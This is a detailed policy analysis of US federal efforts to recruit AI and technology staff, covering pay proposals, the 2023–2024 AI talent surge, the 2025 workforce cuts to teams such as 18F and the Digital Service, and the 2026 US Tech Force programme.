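Homeland Security's system is the best available test of a federal pay system built from scratch, and its results were poor for the first two years. But the department changed pay, applications and assessment at once, and only in a few offices, so the results are weak evidence of how applicants respond to pay. The early failures seem to have come more from the difficulty of building a second personnel system while still running the first. A new pay system for AI staff could run into the same problem. The department opened its system nearly two years late and then took about 17 months to hire 80 people, and frontier AI could change a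 great deal in that time.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Mahmood's plan would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts under what the brief calls a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" authority. Agency heads or their chief AI officers would do the hiring under the Pentagon's exemptions, so no agency would have to design a new pay structure or set of career tracks. However, Mahmood does not say what salary the Pentagon's rules would allow, so it's unclear how close these experts' pay would come to $500,000. The brief also suggests that OPM extend critical position pay to some AI roles, a step that became easier in August.

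Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a separate pay system for AI and data science jobs in national security, exempt from the pay caps on both the General Schedule and the Senior Executive Service, the corps of senior managers. The group argues that no career track or recruiting pilot will reach its full potential while the government pays below the market. It doesn't specify a salary range or a number of jobs. Its other three proposed reforms are a reserve of cleared experts, a joint career track and scholarships.

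The group's sources for this plan include *Enhancing In-House U.S. Government AI Talent*, a March 2025 RAND working paper by Smith, Treyger and colleagues. A second article, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*, describes a RAND study without naming it. For that study, researchers interviewed private-sector recruiting experts, who emphatically agreed that the federal pay scale was insufficient. One recruiter's company paid software engineers more than any GS-15 or senior executive could legally earn.

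The recruiters are a good source on what companies pay, but a weaker one on who would take a government job anyway, because they work mostly with people looking for jobs at companies.

### Is pay really what keeps them out?

The second article also uses the story of Maya, a fictional data science graduate, to show that the pay gap shapes careers from the start. A mid-tier technology firm offers her $145,000, and the Pentagon advertises a GS-7 job at $55,000. Maya applies for the government job despite the salary. She has student loans to pay, so she takes the industry offer after more than five weeks without a reply. The low salary surely makes the wait harder to afford, but a faster answer might have been enough to hire her.

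Other evidence suggests that many people will accept federal pay. In the month after President Biden ordered the hiring surge in 2023, the programmes involved received on average 288% more AI applications than in earlier periods, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. Applying takes very little effort, though, and the average does not show how many applicants could test a frontier model.

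Pay also can't make up for a lack of work. One agency in GAO's 2021 discussion lost most of its AI specialists because they had nothing to do. One participant in the Georgetown discussion that Hague and colleagues summarised thought the government should invest in cutting-edge AI projects, because interesting work is one of its few advantages over other employers. The General Services Administration's guide *Developing and retaining AI talent* names a close link to the agency's mission and support for practitioners as the most powerful tools for keeping AI staff.

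It is harder to tell why agencies have made so little use of the special pay authorities. Only 25 people are on critical pay, out of a possible 800. That could mean agencies don't need to pay more, but it could equally mean the authority was too weak to be worth requesting, since the old rules offered little extra money for a lot of paperwork. The rules changed only in August 2026, and the 2026 figures will also be hard to interpret because the minerals jobs could dominate the total.

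Permission to pay more also comes without added funding. In *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton (2025) reminded agencies that they can use most pay tools without OPM's approval. Yet officials at all five departments in GAO's cybersecurity review named recruitment and inadequate funding as problems, and an agency that cannot afford a 25% bonus does not benefit from permission to offer 50%.

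For people at the leading AI companies, shares may matter more than salary. An engineer who has to sell her stock gives up any future gains on it, and no federal bonus is designed to replace them. OPM seems to recognise the problem, since it plans to let critical-minerals recruits take leave from their private employers and keep their deferred compensation, on top of government salaries of up to $400,000. Northey (2026), in *Trump ups ante for recruiting feds who can secure critical minerals*, still expected that recruiting from Wall Street would not be easy. A similar deal for AI engineers would also bring back the conflict of interest that selling the stock is meant to remove.

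Pay is therefore probably the main obstacle for a fairly small group, the senior specialists who could work at a leading AI company and whom the government wants for years at a time. For junior and mid-level staff, the evidence points more towards slow hiring and badly planned jobs. Nobody has measured this properly. It would help if agencies recorded why candidates turned down offers and what those candidates earned instead.

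### Fairness and cost

If pay matters most for a small group, raising it need not cost much. OPM estimates that filling all 400 minerals jobs at $400,000 would cost $58.8 million a year more than paying the top Executive Schedule rate. Under Mahmood's plan, 24 agencies would each employ 20 experts, and raising the pay of all 480 from $253,100 to $500,000 would cost about $119 million a year. This is very little for the federal government, but each agency would have to fund its share from a budget that also pays its other employees.

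The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. Matching the companies' headcount would be expensive. A permanent government staff of 1,000 at $500,000 each would cost half a billion dollars a year in salaries alone, and the companies could still raise their offers.

The fairness objections came from comments on OPM's new bonus rule. One commenter warned that larger bonuses could create pay gaps between employees doing similar work. An association feared that managers would use their discretion to discriminate, and wanted applicants' identities hidden from the people who set bonuses. One agency asked OPM to restrict the larger bonuses to agencies with documented critical needs, so that it would not be "competing with everyone".

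OPM made none of these changes. It replied that agencies know their own needs best and must keep records, and that OPM can suspend the authority of any agency that misuses it. It also decided not to publish how agencies use the larger bonuses, saying this was unnecessary, and suggested that anyone interested file a freedom of information request.

Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, had a separate bonus programme to keep staff with cybersecurity skills that were hard to replace. The department's inspector general found that CISA was also paying the bonus to employees without mission-critical cybersecurity backgrounds, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*. An AI bonus could go to the wrong people in the same way, especially since agencies have had trouble identifying which of their staff work on AI.

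## The hiring surge of 2023–2024 and the cuts of 2025

The government has tried one large hiring drive for AI staff, using roughly the tools described so far. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave agencies more than 100 AI-related tasks. Section 10.2 called for a surge of AI talent into the civil service. Agencies had to hire under existing law, with help from OPM and the White House, because the section did not create a new pay scale or an academy. By November 2024 they had brought in over 250 people. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Most of the 250 had probably left by April, though the evidence for this is one former official's estimate.

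### How the surge worked

The first deadlines fell 45 days after Biden signed the order. By then, two White House offices had to decide which missions most needed AI staff, which skills to recruit for and which hiring routes were fastest. The deputy chief of staff for policy had to convene an AI and Tech Talent Task Force to speed up and track hiring, and to report to the President within 180 days.

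According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the order's early deadlines, OPM did most of the practical work. Its December 2023 memorandum allowed agencies to use direct hire for grades GS-9 to GS-15 and to make temporary excepted-service appointments to carry out the order. The temporary appointments could last up to four years, and agencies could adjust the usual qualifications for them.

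OPM also ran a pooled hiring round for data scientists. Ten specialists from nine agencies identified the skills the job required, and OPM posted a single announcement in January 2024. Candidates who passed a skills-based assessment could go on a shared list that other agencies with similar vacancies could hire from. The process also meant personnel staff no longer had to judge technical skill on their own.

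The order also relied on three existing programmes. The US Digital Service, a White House team founded in 2014, had more than 200 staff who helped agencies repair their public services. The Presidential Innovation Fellows were senior technologists who advised an agency for a year. The US Digital Corps offered its early-career fellows a permanent job after two years. By February 2024, these programmes and a similar team at the Census Bureau had received about 2,300 applications through a new government web page.

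The AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported that AI applications to the US Digital Service rose by 2,325%, and that 507 of the new applicants had AI or related skills. By the end of March 2024 the service had hired one person for an AI role, with seven more due by the end of August. According to OPM, over 2,000 people registered for the government's online technology job fair that October, and about 3,400 more joined the waiting list. Some of these applicants were surely unsuitable, but the small number of hires was not due to a lack of interest.

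Agencies also hired directly, and about 30% of their AI job announcements used direct-hire authority. The task force's favourite example was the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, which planned to hire 50 AI technologists. The department modelled it on the US Digital Service, as a central team for the department's most pressing problems. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS names Michael Boyce to lead its AI Corps* (2024) lists intercepting fentanyl, combating online child sexual abuse and assessing disaster damage among the corps's first priorities.

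The AI Corps seems to have reached its planned size. The Maryland Governor's Office, which later hired Boyce as an AI adviser, describes it as the largest civilian AI team in the federal government, with 50 senior experts across 22 offices. This description comes from an announcement praising a new appointee, so it is not an independent count. The Corps needed only the authority that OPM had just given every agency, not a separate personnel system like the one the department has for cyber staff.

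### What the counts include

The surge's official numbers cover "AI and AI-enabling roles". The White House budget office defined these as jobs whose main duties are important for successful and responsible AI outcomes, a definition that could cover a great many jobs. The task force's list includes data scientists, computer scientists and software engineers, but also economists and sociologists who study AI's effects, product and programme managers, lawyers, privacy and civil rights specialists, and the recruiters who fill these roles.

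An agency may well need these people, because a team of engineers will not get much done in government without someone to handle privacy law or recruitment. But many of these people could not test a frontier model, and the task force did not say how many of the agencies' hires could.

Two fellowship programs, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps, expected to take on 114 technologists in 2024, of whom 35 would be "AI-specific" and 51 "AI-enabling". If the agencies' own first 150 hires split between those two categories in the same proportion, only about 60 were AI specialists. This is a guess based on a different group of people, but it gives some idea of how much the headline number might overstate the hiring of AI specialists.

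The label also changed. Government Executive (2024) reported the White House's July 2024 figure as a count of "technologists", while OPM's figure that November was for "AI practitioners". OPM's count was the last published before the change of president.

| Date or period | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 March 2024 | Over 150 | People hired directly by agencies into AI and AI-enabling roles |
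| By 31 March 2024 | Over 172 | The same, plus hires through the three technology programmes |
| By 26 July 2024 | Over 200 | "Technologists" hired through the surge |
| By 12 November 2024 | Over 250 | "AI practitioners" who had started work in the past year |
| Planned, April to August 2024 | Over 72 | Further hires through the three programmes |
| Planned, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 500 | Further hires by agencies, excluding the Pentagon |

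The task force wrote that agencies planned to hire over 500 people in addition to those already in place, which brought the full plan to about 744. In July 2024 the government was little more than a quarter of the way there. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* instead treated 500 as the total for the whole surge, so that 200 hires put the government nearly halfway. Agencies told the task force that they would need another 350 people even after the planned hiring.

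The smaller targets were also unclear. The task force said the technology programmes were on track to bring in 94 people by the summer. GAO reported this as 94 additional hires, but in the task force's table the 94 was made up of 22 people already hired and 72 still to come.

Growth between the later counts was also modest. GSA announced that the Digital Corps welcomed 70 new fellows in August 2024, more than 40 of whom would work on AI projects. If OPM included them in its November figure, they account for most of the increase since July.

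The task force's totals left out the Pentagon, which had much larger hiring plans. It intended to hire more than 2,500 people into AI and AI-enabling roles by fiscal 2024 and more than 9,000 by fiscal 2025. The Pentagon could not say who was already in its AI workforce, so it's hard to know how much 9,000 more people would have expanded it.

### Full marks for paperwork

In September 2024 GAO published its audit of the surge and related parts of the order. It selected 13 government-wide requirements that had clear deliverables and were due by the end of March 2024. Seven of them concerned talent. GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13.

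An agency passed if it could show it had done what the order required, and some requirements were minimal. OPM had to "consider" authorising excepted-service appointments. The board that runs a federal fund for modernising technology had to consider giving AI projects priority, and it passed because members had discussed the idea at two meetings. The technology programmes had to write recruitment plans and start carrying them out, but they did not have to hire a set number of people.

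GAO was checking compliance, and its ratings seem fair by that standard. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) went further and announced that agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year, more than 100 in total. The task force tracked hiring, as the order had directed, but neither document measured what the new staff had achieved.

The published descriptions of the new hires' work are short. The task force wrote that they had drafted policy on the government's own use of AI and were advising on the electrical grid and on faster permits. In *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, an April 2025 article for *Time*, Bennett adds that they used AI to shorten waits at the Social Security Administration, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. Nobody has published how much the waits fell, or how much of the improvement depended on the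 new hires.

There were also signs that some new hires would struggle to do any technical work. The task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies. About half said they lacked the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, and about half said there was no clear way to request these resources. The government was hiring people faster than it equipped them, as the 2021 commission had feared.

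The task force recognised that its gains might not last. It asked Congress for sustained funding, including $20 million for AI and technology staff at the US Digital Service, and recommended making the Digital Corps and similar programmes permanent. Nine months later, a president with very different plans for the programmes took office.

### The cuts begin

GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes* describes the main methods the Trump administration used to shrink the federal workforce. The hiring freeze, which also stranded CyberCorps graduates, came first. A "deferred resignation" programme then let employees stay on paid leave if they agreed to resign or retire by the end of September 2025. Agencies also had to decide which probationary employees to keep, and to prepare for layoffs. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team run from the White House, helped push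 through many of these measures.

The best overall numbers come from OPM data in Defense One's *After pushing thousands of federal tech workers to leave last year* (2026). Between 20 January and the end of 2025, 19,519 employees in IT, computer science, data science and telecommunications left the government. The government hired few replacements, so the net loss was 17,228. That is almost 70 times the last reported number of surge hires, although most of those who left ran ordinary computer systems and did not work on AI.

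Formal layoffs removed only about 450 of them. Most of the rest retired, resigned or took the deferred resignation offer, and the administration has stressed that most departures across the government were of this kind. Many former employees don't accept that they left voluntarily. Some say that managers threatened them with layoffs if they refused the offer, and the email announcing the offer warned staff that the government could not fully guarantee their jobs.

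### Four technology teams

The cuts hit several of the teams that the surge had depended on, or that did the same kind of work.

18F was a group of technologists inside the General Services Administration (GSA) who helped other agencies buy and build software. On the night of 28 February 2025, GSA closed it and told its roughly 85 staff that they were losing their jobs. In an email quoted in Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025), an official called the team "non-critical" and cited an instruction to cut non-essential consulting.

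Auditors found that in its early years 18F broke federal rules and cost more than it earned in fees from other agencies. In 2023, the agency's inspector general found that it had misled its customers about whether Login.gov, a sign-in service, met federal standards for checking identity. But by then 18F had completed hundreds of projects, and it went on to help the IRS build Direct File, a free online tax filing system that 25 states were using when the team closed. If cost was the concern, the administration could have kept the parts that paid for themselves.

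Eighty former employees have appealed against the closure of 18F (Heckman, 2025, *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE*). They argue that DOGE singled them out unlawfully and that GSA ignored the rules for layoffs.

The US Digital Service stayed in the White House but became the vehicle for DOGE. On his first day, President Trump renamed it the United States DOGE Service. One former employee told Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*, that they had thought the order must be a joke. In late February, 21 engineers, product managers and other staff from the old service resigned together. They wrote that they could no longer honour their oath at DOGE and, as Slodysko and Tau (2025) report in *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse*, warned that many of Musk's recruits were political ideologues without the necessary skills.

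The White House press secretary replied, "Don't let the door kick you on the way out," according to Michigan Public (2025). The conversion has some logic, since a team already working inside agencies is a reasonable starting point for an administration that wants to change how they use computers. But the old service had persuaded senior people to take a pay cut for a particular mission, and the conversion changed that mission.

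The Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, which the 2021 commission's staff had consulted, nearly disappeared. TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reported that the team had 14 employees by April 2025 and that 11 of them planned to take deferred resignation by the end of the month. Its director, Jennifer Hay, who was also leaving, said "Either we die quickly or we die slowly" in The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*.

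Most of the team's decline came before DOGE, however. The team had 82 engineers, data scientists and computer scientists in 2020, according to the U.S. Army's *'SWAT team of nerds' tackles tough tech challenges*. Unless the two counts use very different definitions, it had shrunk by more than four-fifths before the 2025 cuts. During that time, the Pentagon folded it into the larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

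That office was also losing people. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* named half a dozen senior officials who had left by spring 2025 and quoted an unnamed official who called the organisation "clearly in crisis". The Pentagon would not say how many of its staff had taken the resignation offers. It said the departures were part of an effort to match its people better to its functions, and showed that its former officials were in demand in the private sector. DefenseScoop reported that budget papers later showed the office had abolished its technology directorate. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the new chief, who had arrived in April, left in December to work on missile defence, and the department appointed an acting head.

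Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) gives the clearest account of the effects of the losses. The platform, Advana, brings together the Pentagon's data on supplies, contracts and finance. It had more than 72,000 users by 2023 and badly needed an upgrade, partly to make room for AI tools. Its office then lost two of the system's top architects and their supporting staff. The article puts the loss at nearly 60% of the workers but doesn't make clear whether that means the whole office or only the Advana team. Promised upgrades were repeatedly delayed, and in July 2025 the Pentagon paused a $15 billion contract meant to bring in more companies.

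This is close to what the 2021 commission said would happen to an agency without technical staff. The Pentagon had plenty of money for contractors, but it needed its own people to find and understand its data and to check that new software was secure. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," one official said. The Pentagon replied that claims of dysfunction were unfounded and that it was speeding up its use of AI. The officials who described the delays were anonymous, but the contract pause and the missed upgrades were evident.

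### Why recent hires were easy to lose

New federal employees serve a probationary or trial period of one or two years, depending on the job, and have few protections until it ends. When agencies began dismissing probationary staff in February 2025, the surge was less than 16 months old, so everyone hired during it on a two-year trial was still in that trial period. Those with a one-year probation were still on probation if they had started within the past twelve months.

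GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) describes how the rules for keeping probationary employees changed in 2025. Previously, an agency had to consider whether the employee's performance and conduct were good enough. Under an order that Trump signed in April 2025, it may also consider its own needs and whether the employee advances its goals. Employees now have to show that keeping them is in the public interest, and the agency has to certify this in the last 30 days of the probationary period. An agency can therefore let an excellent engineer go because it no longer wants the project she works on.

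Removing an established employee is much harder than removing a probationary one. The agency usually has to carry out a formal layoff, which must follow set rules and which staff can contest, as 18F's staff did. Temporary staff are even easier to lose than probationary staff, because the agency only has to let their appointments expire. The surge had relied heavily on short-term appointments. OPM's special excepted-service appointments had a four-year limit, and Presidential Innovation Fellows were meant to stay for only one year.

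The surge was quick to undo for some of the same reasons it had been quick to start. Recruiting everyone into permanent posts would have taken longer, and most of them would still have faced a one-year probation. But a programme that hires mostly on short terms depends on the support of whoever is in charge whenever those terms end.

The courts gave probationary staff little protection. Judges at first ordered agencies to reinstate those who had been dismissed, but the Supreme Court put those orders on hold. In September 2025 a federal court in California ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire people, and the government has appealed. OPM had said in March that it was not telling agencies to take any specific action and that the agencies made their own decisions.

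GAO found that 19% of probationary employees across 11 departments and agencies left in 2025, compared with 15% of all employees. That gap is smaller than news coverage at the time suggested, and nearly four-fifths of the probationary departures were recorded as voluntary. The gap varied widely by department. The rates were about 18% and 11% at Homeland Security, which houses the AI Corps, and 28% and 21% at the Commerce Department, which houses the federal AI testing centre. At the Pentagon there was no real difference. The probationary figures are imperfect because they also include long-serving employees on probation after a promotion to manager.

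### How many of the surge's hires left?

There is no official count of the AI experts who left. The only estimate comes from Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter hired by the Biden administration in early 2024, who says she helped bring in about 250 AI experts. In April 2025 she told Bennett that about 10% of them were still in the federal government, which would mean about 225 had left in three months.

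Quirarte was well placed to know, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so she was presumably relying on her contacts. The White House did not respond to Bennett's questions. Several other former officials told Bennett that most of the hires had been quickly pushed out. They said DOGE had fired hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed terms, along with others at 18F and the US Digital Service.

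An exit rate of 90% is far above any in GAO's figures, but it is possible because the people hired in the surge worked in the teams that DOGE took over or closed. Some would have left anyway because their one-year fellowships were ending.

The Digital Corps gives some reason to think the estimate is too low. More than 40 of the fellows who started in August 2024 were there to work on AI, and the cohort as a whole seems to have stayed, since 70 people joined that year and 71 graduated two years later. The estimate may have left these fellows out, but if Quirarte's 250 included those 40, they alone would make up 16% of the total, more than the estimated 10% who stayed.

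There does not seem to be even an estimate for the AI Corps. Boyce has left. Homeland Security said managers had identified "non-mission critical" staff among its probationary employees, according to The Hill, but the statement covered the whole department and did not mention AI. OPM could probably settle the question from its personnel records if agencies had marked which jobs belonged to the surge.

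### The argument over the cuts

The administration generally argued that the government employed too many people and wasted too much money. A Homeland Security spokesperson told The Hill that the cuts were removing "egregious waste and incompetence" that had built up over decades. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, conceded in January 2026 that there had been "quite a bit of disruption" but said that disruption is not always bad and that major systems had not failed across the board. Kupor said that agencies had lacked technical skills for years before Trump took office. Asked whether layoffs had ever gone too far, he said that this was not a surprising outcome and that you do your best with the information you have.

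Some of the cuts were reasonable. New presidents are entitled to drop their predecessors' projects, and part of the surge was meant to serve goals Trump did not share, such as advancing equity through AI policy. Since nobody had measured what the hires achieved, their defenders could not easily show what the government would lose without them.

Firing probationary employees did not fit the stated reasons of waste and incompetence, which have little to do with how recently someone joined. A probationary engineer may be the only person in the office who understands the new system. The AFGE, the largest federal employees' union, argued that the government had no evidence of poor performance and was firing people because they were easy to fire and had joined before Trump took office. The union has an interest in saying this, but the later rule change gives its argument some support, because performance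 is no longer the only ground for ending a trial period.

On 3 April 2025, the White House budget director told agencies to recruit people with experience designing, deploying and scaling AI systems. Former officials told Bennett that agencies had just let many such people go by then. Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025) found the same pattern elsewhere, with agencies hurriedly rehiring staff to keep services running while the uncertainty encouraged many skilled workers to leave.

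Defense One reports that the loss of technology staff stalled an overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed work to modernise the tax authority's computers. These are not AI projects, and they would have been vulnerable whatever happened to the hiring surge.

The effect on future recruits may matter more. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's national AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would now think twice before working for the government. Kupor has said that the turmoil "unequivocally" did not hurt recruitment, but neither he nor Mulligan is neutral. Tech Force had recruited 500 engineers by November 2026, about half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), though a slow start could have many causes.

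### What survived

The direct-hire authority remained in effect after the order that had prompted it was revoked. Keeping it required no resources, and it was as useful to agencies under Trump as it had been under Biden.

The Digital Corps survived even though it belonged to a unit of the General Services Administration whose head told staff that the unit would become "at least 50% smaller", as FedScoop reported. The corps graduated its largest class in July 2026. Some fellows had updated the website of the government's security programme for cloud software, and others had helped the Agriculture Department speed up environmental reviews, according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). Kupor said at the ceremony that the government "has starved for talent".

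Nobody has explained why the corps was spared. It may have helped that its fellows are junior and cost fairly little, that they work inside agencies that asked for them, or that the programme had no significant conflict with DOGE.

The record class mostly reflects recruiting in 2024, when the surge peaked and the corps had over 2,000 applicants. The two earlier classes had 38 and 48 fellows, MeriTalk reported, and 95% of the first class's graduates stayed in government. GSA (2026) reported a rate of 87% for the latest class, a small drop considering the cuts of 2025, when these fellows must have seen many colleagues leave.

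Unlike the AI surge, cybersecurity reform has a regular check on whether changes last. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to devise a national cyber strategy, made 82 recommendations in March 2020. A successor project has scored them every year since 2021. It counts a recommendation as implemented once Congress has passed it, the President has ordered it or someone has taken other definitive action, and it can later revoke that status.

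| Year | Recommendations fully implemented |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% |
| 2022 | 30% |
| 2023 | 40% |
| 2024 | 48% |
| 2025 | 35% |

Implementation fell in 2025 for the first time since scoring began. Ma (2025) calculates in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* that nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations lost that status in a single year. The reasons include proposals to cut about a third of the staff at CISA, the Homeland Security cyber agency, and the closure of a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats.

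The scores depend on judgement, and the project that awards them also campaigns for the recommendations, so a neutral scorer might have been less severe. Most of the 82 recommendations do not concern hiring. But the method suits the problem much better than a single audit. GAO checked the talent surge once, in mid-2024, when the task force was still meeting and the new hires were still employed.

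## The US Tech Force, 2025–2026

In February 2025, agencies began dismissing technologists who were still on probation. On 15 December, the Trump administration announced that it wanted to hire 1,000 technologists through a new programme, the US Tech Force. The programme places mostly early-career engineers and data specialists in agencies for about two years. By the time of the announcement, the government had lost about 317,000 employees under President Trump and hired about 68,000, according to figures from Kupor in FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government*.

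The administration presented this as consistent with its existing policy. Kupor said in March 2026 that it still wanted a leaner government, but that only 7% of federal employees were under 30, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The President's AI Action Plan also called for agencies to adopt AI faster, which required people who could make it work. Two-year terms suit both aims because they bring in engineers without adding permanent staff. Kupor said at the launch that the goal was not to sign people up for "a 40-year career".

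The cuts had made the age problem worse, though. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, found that the share of employees under 30 fell in 2025. It blamed the hiring freeze and the firing of probationary staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing* (2026).

### How a fellow gets a job

Applicants register on the Tech Force website and apply through USAJOBS. OPM gives them a standard technical test, reviews their résumés and interviews them, eliminating anyone who fails a stage. OPM puts the rest on lists that it shares with agencies, which choose whom to hire. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), a set of instructions for the department's personnel offices, describes a second route, in which people nominated by technology companies apply through announcements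 that don't appear in public searches.

Fellows join the excepted service under an authority for fellowships and exchanges. An agency can extend a fellow's two-year term to four years, but fellows have no right to another federal job afterwards. OPM can exempt the posts from an agency's limit on staff numbers. This exemption would have helped the agencies in GAO's 2021 discussion that had reached their limits, but they would still have had to fund the salaries.

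Agencies decide what the fellows work on and pay for everything. Many fellows work in their own self-contained teams, and Kupor planned on about 30 to 40 people at most large agencies, according to Mahmood. OPM wanted experienced managers from technology companies to lead these teams while on leave from their employers.

The programme's first partners were 29 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. OPM later added nine more, among them Cisco and Scale AI. Anthropic is on neither list. The partners offer training and speakers, nominate employees and help create a route into private-sector jobs for people who finish, but they have not promised to hire anyone.

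Tech Force advertises pay of about $150,000 to $200,000, slightly more than the range Kupor gave at the launch. The US Digital Corps starts its fellows in Washington at $86,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The Digital Corps hires at GS-9 and Tech Force at GS-14. One person familiar with Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that its candidates lacked the experience and skills usual at GS-14, and wondered how their new colleagues would react.

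Those colleagues have some reason to be annoyed. Generous pay probably helps recruitment, but a quick answer seems to matter more to junior engineers, and Tech Force kept its recruits waiting after raising the salary.

### From 35,000 names to 500 engineers

Kupor wanted the first 1,000 people in place by the end of March 2026. In practice, nobody started until about May.

| Date | Number | What it covers |
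|---|---|---|
| First month | Over 35,000 | Expressions of interest |
| Mid-April 2026 | Just over 700 | Screened candidates on OPM's lists |
| 27 May 2026 | About 200 | People hired, of whom about 10 had started |
| 2 June 2026 | 911 | Screened candidates on OPM's lists |
| June 2026 | About 60 | People who had started |
| August 2026 | About 300 | People hired |
| 17 November 2026 | About 500 | People who had started |

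Expressing interest takes much less effort than applying, so the 35,000 figure is less impressive than it looks. Still, it suggests that Tech Force, like the 2023 surge, attracted attention easily.

The June lists were a tighter constraint. Even if the 911 people on them included none of the 200 already hired, agencies would have had to hire nearly nine in ten of the 911 to reach 1,000. OPM's older Presidential Management Fellows programme also screened people centrally and left the hiring to agencies, but it had a much lower hiring rate. In the ten years before it closed in 2025, on average half of its finalists never got a federal post, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

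Hiring has been much faster since June. About 440 people started between the June count and 17 November, or roughly 80 to 96 a month, depending on when in June the earlier count was made. At that rate, Tech Force would reach 1,000 between late April and late May 2027, more than a year after the original target. The first terms don't end until 2028, so the estimate only has to allow for early departures.

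Keeping 1,000 people in post is easier than reaching that number. If everyone stays for exactly two years, agencies need 500 new starters a year, or about 42 a month. If people stay for 18 months on average, agencies need 667 a year. The recent pace is enough for either. It is also roughly enough for OPM's more ambitious plan of a new cohort every year, which would eventually put 2,000 people in post if each cohort had 1,000.

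The timing of the departures could be a bigger problem. At the recent pace, about two-thirds of the first 1,000 fellows will have started by 20 January 2027. Unless agencies extend them, these fellows' terms will have ended by the time the next president takes office two years later. That president could shrink the programme just by not replacing them.

Even 1,000 people would replace less than 6% of the technology staff the government lost, net of hiring, in 2025. Tech Force can be useful without replacing all of them, but 500 engineers spread across more than a dozen departments will not restore those departments to their earlier staffing levels.

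### Why it started slowly

In late May, about 190 of the 200 people hired had not yet started work. The delay came between the accepted offer and the first day, a stage where agencies also lose time with ordinary recruits.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development, for example, was just beginning background checks on the people it had chosen. Its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, said in FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) that the candidates were impressive and that he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding was slow even when Tech Force supplied the candidates.

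Kupor conceded that he was "learning the government hiring process does take time". Agencies were not used to hiring from central lists, and some personnel officials were confused about which of the usual rules applied, including one that gives priority to laid-off federal employees. That rule does not apply to Tech Force, so the programme gave no priority to technologists the government had just laid off.

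In its June memo, OPM asked agencies to fix delays in arranging interview panels, classifying jobs, confirming funding, starting security checks and onboarding new hires. Agencies handle nearly all of these steps themselves, and central screening doesn't speed them up. The Institute for Law & AI had warned of this early in the year. It suggested that agencies let fellows start on interim security clearances. To keep agencies from competing for the same people, it also suggested that OPM match candidates to agencies, much as a national system matches new doctors to hospitals.

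Officials also disagreed over veterans' preference. Tech Force's hiring authority does not require public advertising, but OPM advertises the jobs and applies the preference to its candidate lists. Using OPM's direct-hire authority, which is available to agencies for AI work, would have avoided the preference.

Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, the GSA programme that checks the security of cloud software used by the government. In a LinkedIn post in the summer of 2026, he wrote that veterans' preference was making it hard to hire through Tech Force. *GSA official put on leave for social media post* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on 30 July that GSA had put him on leave. An outside expert on the federal workforce told Newhouse that many hiring rules, including this one, had become procedural hurdles because nobody had updated them for decades. Waterman was back at work by 26 August, according to *FedRAMP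 Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026).

Waterman's complaint is plausible, but its importance is hard to judge. Veterans on a Tech Force list have passed the same tests as everyone else, so the preference shouldn't make a manager hire someone who can't write code. It can still stop a manager from choosing the best-suited candidate, and OPM has not published how often that happens. Suspending an official who describes the problem in public makes it less likely that anyone will find out. The suspension came weeks after OPM asked agencies to report obstacles to hiring.

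### How many of them work on AI?

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025) described the planned recruits as 1,000 artificial intelligence experts, but OPM had no separate list for AI candidates. Its lists in June had 911 candidates: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts.

The planned projects are also a mix of AI and other technical work. Egypt Independent reported that Kupor's examples included putting advanced AI into drones and other weapons, using AI to improve intelligence at the State Department, and building the online platform for Trump Accounts at the tax authority. The first two are clearly AI work, while the third is mainly a large software project. At Housing and Urban Development, fellows will modernise the department's systems. Kupor wants some fellows at OPM to look for fraud in federal employees'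 health insurance, which is data science and may or may not involve much AI.

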